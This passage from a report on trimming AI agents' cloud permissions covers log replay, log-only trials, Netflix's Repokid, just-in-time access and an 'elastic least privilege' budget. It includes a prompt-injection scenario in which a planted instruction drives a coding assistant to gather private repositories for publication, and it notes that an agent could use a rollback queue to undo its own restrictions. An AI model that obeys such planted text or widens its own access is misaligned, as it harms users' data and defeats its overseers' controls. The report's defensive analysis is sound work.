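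A more informative study would give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong log findings about a real agent and record how often they followed each. None of these studies did that. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there is little research on how signals of a system's confidence affect security analysts, especially when one kind of error does more harm than another. Permission reviews are a clear example of this imbalance. On the present evidence, it seems reasonable to expect some deference to log findings, and more from reviewers who are rushed or don't know the agent.

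### When the reviewer is an AI

A company might use a language model to do the review instead. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested a similar arrangement in which models looked for vulnerabilities in code using notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were fabricated, either as false assurances that a missing safety check was present or as false alarms that an existing check was missing.

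The study included 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the check and found it.

If permission reviews work similarly, an AI reviewer would be more likely to accept a wrong reason to keep a permission, such as "used every week", than a wrong reason to remove one. This is a guess, because the study was about code. A reviewer can check the tool's claim against the code itself, but a permission list doesn't show what the agent is for.

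Liu and Gao found that instructions in the prompt didn't reliably reduce this deference. It worked better to check each of the tool's claims in a separate call to the model and show the model which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for another model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

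Software can show human reviewers the evidence without recommending a decision. *ContextBuddy* (2025) does this for security alerts by presenting evidence for and against each possible type of event. According to the paper, delaying a recommendation until the person has thought about the case can also reduce over-reliance, but may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for a security team that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report. The analysts make the final decision because it depends on local knowledge. An assistant for access reviews could save an agent's owner a lot of time by collecting the agent's last use of each permission, its recent policy changes and the reasons recorded at earlier reviews.

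Asking the owner to list the agent's current tasks and emergency duties before showing them any usage data could also help, because the findings can't influence the list. The software can then show where the list and the log differ. This would take longer, so it may be worth doing only for high-risk agents.

A team can also look for signs of deference in its own records. Baumer and colleagues suggest asking a second person to check the decisions of reviewers who finish unusually quickly or accept everything. They caution against automatically rejecting these decisions, because accepting everything could be correct.

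None of this helps if the owner never responds. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* describes a setting that automatically applies the system's recommendations when reviewers don't answer. Used for agents, it would base the decision on log analysis alone when no one has supplied any context. That could be sensible for an unused permission that is easy to grant again, since it would otherwise stay in place indefinitely. If no one answers about a restore or decryption permission, the question should go to another person who knows the system.

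## How can a cut be tested, staged and undone?

A team can often find out whether removing a permission is a mistake before the agent fails at real work. It can replay past requests against the new policy, run the agent's test tasks, and record which live requests the new policy would refuse. It can then apply the cut to one agent, watch the results, and either extend the cut or restore the permission. Software doesn't always help with these steps. According to the conference talk abstract *Least Privilege is a Conversation* (fwd:cloudsec, 2026), most approaches that build policies from usage leave the user to work out how to apply the new policy.

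### Replaying past requests

In a replay, software takes requests from the log and checks whether the new policy would have allowed each one. The requests don't run, so a replay is quick and safe. AWS has a simulator that tests whether a policy would allow a given request, and Google Cloud has one that replays recent access attempts against a proposed policy.

Suppose a team removes the permissions an agent hasn't used for 90 days, then replays the requests from those 90 days. It should find no refusals, because it designed the cut around those requests. A clean result shows only that the team wrote the new policy without mistakes, such as naming the wrong folder or overlooking a second agent that shares the role. To learn more about what the agent needs, the team has to replay requests that the analysis didn't use, such as those from the last year-end.

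A replay can't reveal a need that never appeared in the log. AWS didn't log many actions, as Travis McPeak pointed out in Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021), so a replay would have missed any use of them. McPeak had led the development of Netflix's permission-reduction tool Repokid and was by then advising a vendor that sold an alternative.

Agents add another problem, because each request may depend on the result of the one before. If the new policy would refuse the third request in a logged task, the rest of that task's log doesn't reliably show what the agent would have done under that policy, since it might have stopped, retried or found another route.

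A replay should produce refusals when the owner has decided to remove a permission that the agent still uses. The team can then trace each refused request to a task and check that it wants that task to stop.

### Running the agent's test tasks

Test tasks show what the agent does when the new policy blocks a call. The team applies the policy in a copy of the agent's working environment, gives the agent a set of typical jobs and checks the results. This can reveal that the agent needs a call missing from the log, or that it invents a figure because it can no longer read a database. The set should include the rare duties that the owner has named, such as restoring a database from a backup, but the tests will miss any work that nobody thought to include.

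The team should run each task several times, because an agent may choose different tools each time. If the agent uses a permission in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and the team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The team should also run the tasks under the old policy, so that it doesn't blame the cut for failures that would have happened anyway.

Testing too soon after a cut can give a false pass, because the agent may still be using permissions that the team thinks are gone. AWS describes developers who remove permissions during automated testing and notice that some changes don't take effect immediately. One safeguard is to try a harmless action that the new policy forbids, and start the tests only when AWS consistently refuses it.

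### Recording refusals without enforcing them

In log-only mode, the system checks each live request against the old policy and the new one. It follows the old policy, so the agent keeps working, but it records every request the new policy would have refused. The team can then see needs that arose after the analysis, including those created by new kinds of task.

AppArmor, which restricts what programs can do on Linux, has a mode that logs violations without blocking them, and Microsoft offers a similar report-only mode for its sign-in policies. Such modes are less common for cloud role permissions. A team can build one into the server that handles the agent's tool calls, but it would miss anything the agent does outside that server, such as running a shell command.

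A log-only trial records future use for a limited time, so it can also be too short. It records a needed permission sooner when several agents do the same job. The table shows the chance of recording at least one use of a permission that each agent needs once every 90 days on average.

| Agents in the trial | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14% | 28% |
| 5 | 32% | 54% | 81% |
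| 20 | 79% | 96% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the agents' needs arise independently. If all twenty agents close their accounts on the same day each quarter, a trial with twenty is no more likely to include that day than a trial with one.

Log-only mode is a poor choice for an excess permission dangerous enough to remove immediately, because an attacker can still use the permission throughout the trial. It also can't show how the agent would react to a real refusal. A recorded refusal doesn't prove that the agent needs the permission, since many agents choose more powerful tools than their tasks require.

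### Cutting one agent's access first

Token Security (2026), a vendor, recommends starting with one workload, one owner and one policy change that the team can test. The team then extends the change to a small batch and reads the refused calls immediately. If several identities lose access at once, any failure is hard to trace. Token Security gives no measurements, but its advice fits the experience of Microsoft's and Cloudflare's engineers, who had trouble finding the causes of their outages.

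Staging requires a separate role for each agent, or at least each group, and a good test of whether to continue. Microsoft removed anonymous access one region at a time, but a faulty health assessment let the mistake spread. In AWS, a role's policy applies in every region, so a change to it can't be limited to one. *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, by Bengtson and McPeak, discusses this problem. When Bengtson restricted where some roles' credentials would work, he spent what he called the most stressful six hours of his life watching for a drop in the number of people streaming.

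Refused calls are the obvious thing to monitor after a cut, but they can be hard to interpret. Bengtson says some AWS services report that a policy explicitly denied a call, while others report only that the caller was unauthorised. He found refusals a poor sign of stolen credentials because they had many ordinary causes, including Repokid removing a rarely used permission. A team testing a cut is looking for refusals with that last cause, so it should filter them by the permission it removed.

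The agent's overall success rate is a slow way to detect damage. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700 tasks before the cut and nearly 700 after it, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The team will learn more quickly by examining the tasks in which a refusal occurred and comparing their results, duration and cost with those of similar earlier tasks. It should also check a sample of tasks without refusals, because if the cut removed a tool from the agent's list, the agent may never try to use it and may do worse work without causing any refusals.

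The trial should last until the agent has done the kinds of work that might require the permission. If something breaks, someone has to rerun the failed jobs and correct any reports the agent wrote without all its data, besides restoring the permission. These repairs are much easier if the team recorded when it removed the permission.

### Repokid: automatic removal at Netflix

Repokid is a well-documented example of automatic permission removal that can be undone. It managed the permissions of conventional applications on AWS. Each new application at Netflix received a default set of permissions, which Bengtson and McPeak say covered 90% to 95% of cases. In *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), McPeak explains that Netflix recorded which permissions the application used, and after a set period Repokid rewrote the application's policy without the unused ones. An application that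 nobody used any more eventually lost all its permissions.

Netflix's *Repokid*, the tool's documentation, describes several safeguards:

- By default, Repokid leaves roles alone until they are 90 days old.
- A scheduled cut waits another seven days by default.
- Administrators can exclude a role that is known to need occasional actions missing from the usage record.
- Repokid keeps a copy of each version of a policy it encounters, so an administrator can restore an earlier one.

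Netflix's security team also told developers about cuts in advance and let them opt out. Applications that rarely needed their permissions went through manual review instead. The team's rule was to remove a permission only if it could easily restore it. Developers could usually get a permission back after a quick conversation, since Repokid would remove it again if it went unused.

McPeak told Farrow that the team could fix a broken application "with the push of a button". But according to the documentation, rolling back can be destructive if done carelessly. One likely reason is that an old policy may lack permissions added since and include others that the team removed for good reason. Restoring only the missing permission avoids both problems.

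Rolling back a policy can also grant permissions. Repokid can accept rollback commands through a message queue, and its documentation suggests guarding the queue instead of opening it directly to developers. An AI agent should have no access to such a queue, because it could use it to reverse its own restrictions.

Bengtson and McPeak admit that they inconvenienced some developers. But neither their talk nor the interview includes figures for how many permissions Repokid removed or how many cuts the team reversed, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Repokid records the number of permissions each role has over time, so a company that used it could at least work out how many permissions it removed.

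The case is also only a rough guide to AI agents. McPeak said Repokid "eventually generates perfect least-privilege policies", because an application uses every permission it keeps. This assumes that the application needs every permission it uses, which is riskier to assume of an agent that sometimes picks the wrong tool. Repokid also relied on applications behaving the same way from day to day. The system is now old, and its public code last changed in July 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

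### How much of the removal to automate

Google is more cautious about automatic removal. Its recommender is designed to predict future needs, but Google Cloud's *Role recommendations best practices* warns that applying a recommendation can break access.

Google therefore advises customers to decide how much automation they are comfortable with. For example, a customer might apply most recommendations automatically but manually review any that would change more than a certain number of permissions, or that would grant or revoke a particular role.

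For agents, the number of permissions is probably the less useful of these tests. A team could instead list the permissions whose removal would cause serious or slow-to-appear problems, such as those for recovery and decryption, and have a person review any proposal that affects them. It could apply the other proposals automatically, as long as it has tested how to restore the permissions.

### Giving a permission back on request

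A team that isn't sure whether an agent needs a permission can remove it and let the agent request it when necessary. Each request specifies the operation, the resource and the task. Once a person or an automatic rule approves the request, the system issues a credential that expires. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes this as just-in-time access and applies it to people and software.

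Not every permission request needs a person to review it. Netflix built a self-service tool, ConsoleMe, that can apply low-risk requests automatically, according to AWS's *Untangling multi-account management with ConsoleMe*. When a person does decide, the explanation they see should come from the system's own records because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, a planted instruction could control the agent's explanation of why it needs the access.

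Delay is the main drawback when an agent works unattended. If people approve requests only from nine to five on weekdays, a request made at a random time has a 76% chance of arriving when nobody is there. The average wait is about 15 hours, even if people respond instantly during those hours. That delay is acceptable for an agent that tidies old files but not for one that restores a failed database.

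On-demand access can still be the best choice for a rare emergency. In the earlier example with invented costs, the expected harm from keeping the restore permission was $1,000 over 90 days, and the expected cost of removing it was $5,000. Suppose approval takes half an hour and each hour of outage costs $20,000. If there is an even chance that the agent needs the permission and a 2% chance of a database failure, the expected cost of waiting for approval is $100.

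If nobody answers the request, however, the agent is no better off than if the team had removed the permission completely. If *p* is the chance of that, the expected cost of on-demand access is

$5,000*p* + $100(1 − *p*)

This is below $1,000 if *p* is less than about 18%. The calculation ignores the small risk of misuse while the permission is active, but it suggests that the reliability of the approval process matters more than its speed. A team could measure *p* by making test requests at night and at weekends.

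An agent whose write permission expires while it is moving a set of files may leave some in the old place and some in the new. The system could renew a permission while the task is still running, up to a fixed limit, and the agent could save its progress so that it can resume safely.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a system that would handle most requests without a person. An agent begins with a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets a wider envelope, the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. The agent can borrow permissions from the envelope for a limited period, called a lease. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time.

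The organisation's security team also sets a ceiling, which forbids dangerous combinations. The paper's main example is a version of the lethal trifecta in which the ability to change things counts the same as outside communication. The cost per minute of the borrowed permissions is

*s* × Σ(*h* × *w*)

Here *w* is the power of each permission. The paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and is higher for permissions requested soon after other requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

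*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the proportion of the combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

Parkinson and colleagues apply this to the GitHub assistant, with a budget of up to 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. The assistant reads public issues, which are untrusted input, so holding permission to read a public repository's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to that repository would raise this to at least 12 units a minute, because the total power would become 4 and the multiplier 3.

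To fix a failing build, the assistant borrows read access for six minutes while it finds the fault. It then keeps read access and adds write access for another six minutes. Together they use 14 units a minute because this is its second request. It returns both permissions when it finishes, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

In a second scenario, a planted instruction directs the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant gets temporary read access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. The ceiling then blocks its attempt to open a public pull request, because the session already combines untrusted input with private data. This restriction remains after the read permissions expire, since the assistant may still have the code.

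If a request exceeds the budget, it goes to the owner, who can approve extra units. In the attack, the owner would see one request covering 22 private repositories during what was supposed to be an issue summary, which is more informative than 22 separate prompts. Requests in the example expire after 30 minutes without an answer, so an agent working overnight could still get stuck.

The budget limits how much borrowed power an agent can hold and for how long, whatever the agent does. With these settings and no extra units, an agent could hold at most 900 units (power multiplied by minutes) in an hour, with 600 from its starting balance and 300 from refills. The budget doesn't limit the harm an agent can do with that access. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, and in the attack it held access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues therefore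 recommend that any permission whose misuse can't be reversed should fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal on working agents, and its numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. Its guarantees depend on every credential going through the system, so a forgotten token on the agent's machine would defeat them. They also depend on correct labels for which tools handle sensitive data. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work.

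It's unclear whether agents would choose permissions that use less of their budget if they could see how much each one uses. In the tool-choice test with privilege labels, the labels alone often only delayed the use of a stronger tool. That is a reason for doubt, although those labels weren't tied to a budget.

### Should agents hold any standing permissions?

Some approaches go further and rely entirely on task scoping, so that agents hold no permissions between tasks. If this worked well, there would be little need to cut permissions periodically, because unused ones would not build up.

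Granting permissions separately for each task protects a new agent from its first day, whereas log analysis needs months of history. An attacker who takes control of the agent during one task gets only that task's permissions. The records also link each permission to a task, so a reviewer can see why the agent had it.

But somebody still has to decide what the system may grant. If a rule automatically approves anything within the envelope, an agent with no standing permissions can obtain everything in the envelope by asking, and so can an attacker who controls it. If V is the envelope and N is what the agent's work needs, the excess has moved from the standing grant to

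V \ N

The envelope can grow the way a standing grant does. Someone widens it for a project, the project ends, and nobody narrows it. Parkinson and colleagues raise a similar concern about the baseline in their proposal, where individually reasonable additions can add up to too much access. Reviewing the envelope still requires a log of what the agent has requested and an owner who knows which rare tasks remain.

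This review should be easier than a review of standing permissions. An unneeded permission in the envelope does less harm, because the agent has to request it before using it, and the request leaves a record. The owner can therefore keep more permissions for rare work and review them less often. But removing a needed permission still stops the agent, and the system may fail to grant something a task needs, as Noyan's predictors sometimes did.

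Some agents also have tasks with no clear end. An agent that monitors a network day and night needs to read the network's logs all the time. If its permission lasts as long as the task, it is a standing permission in practice, and the owner has to review it like any other.
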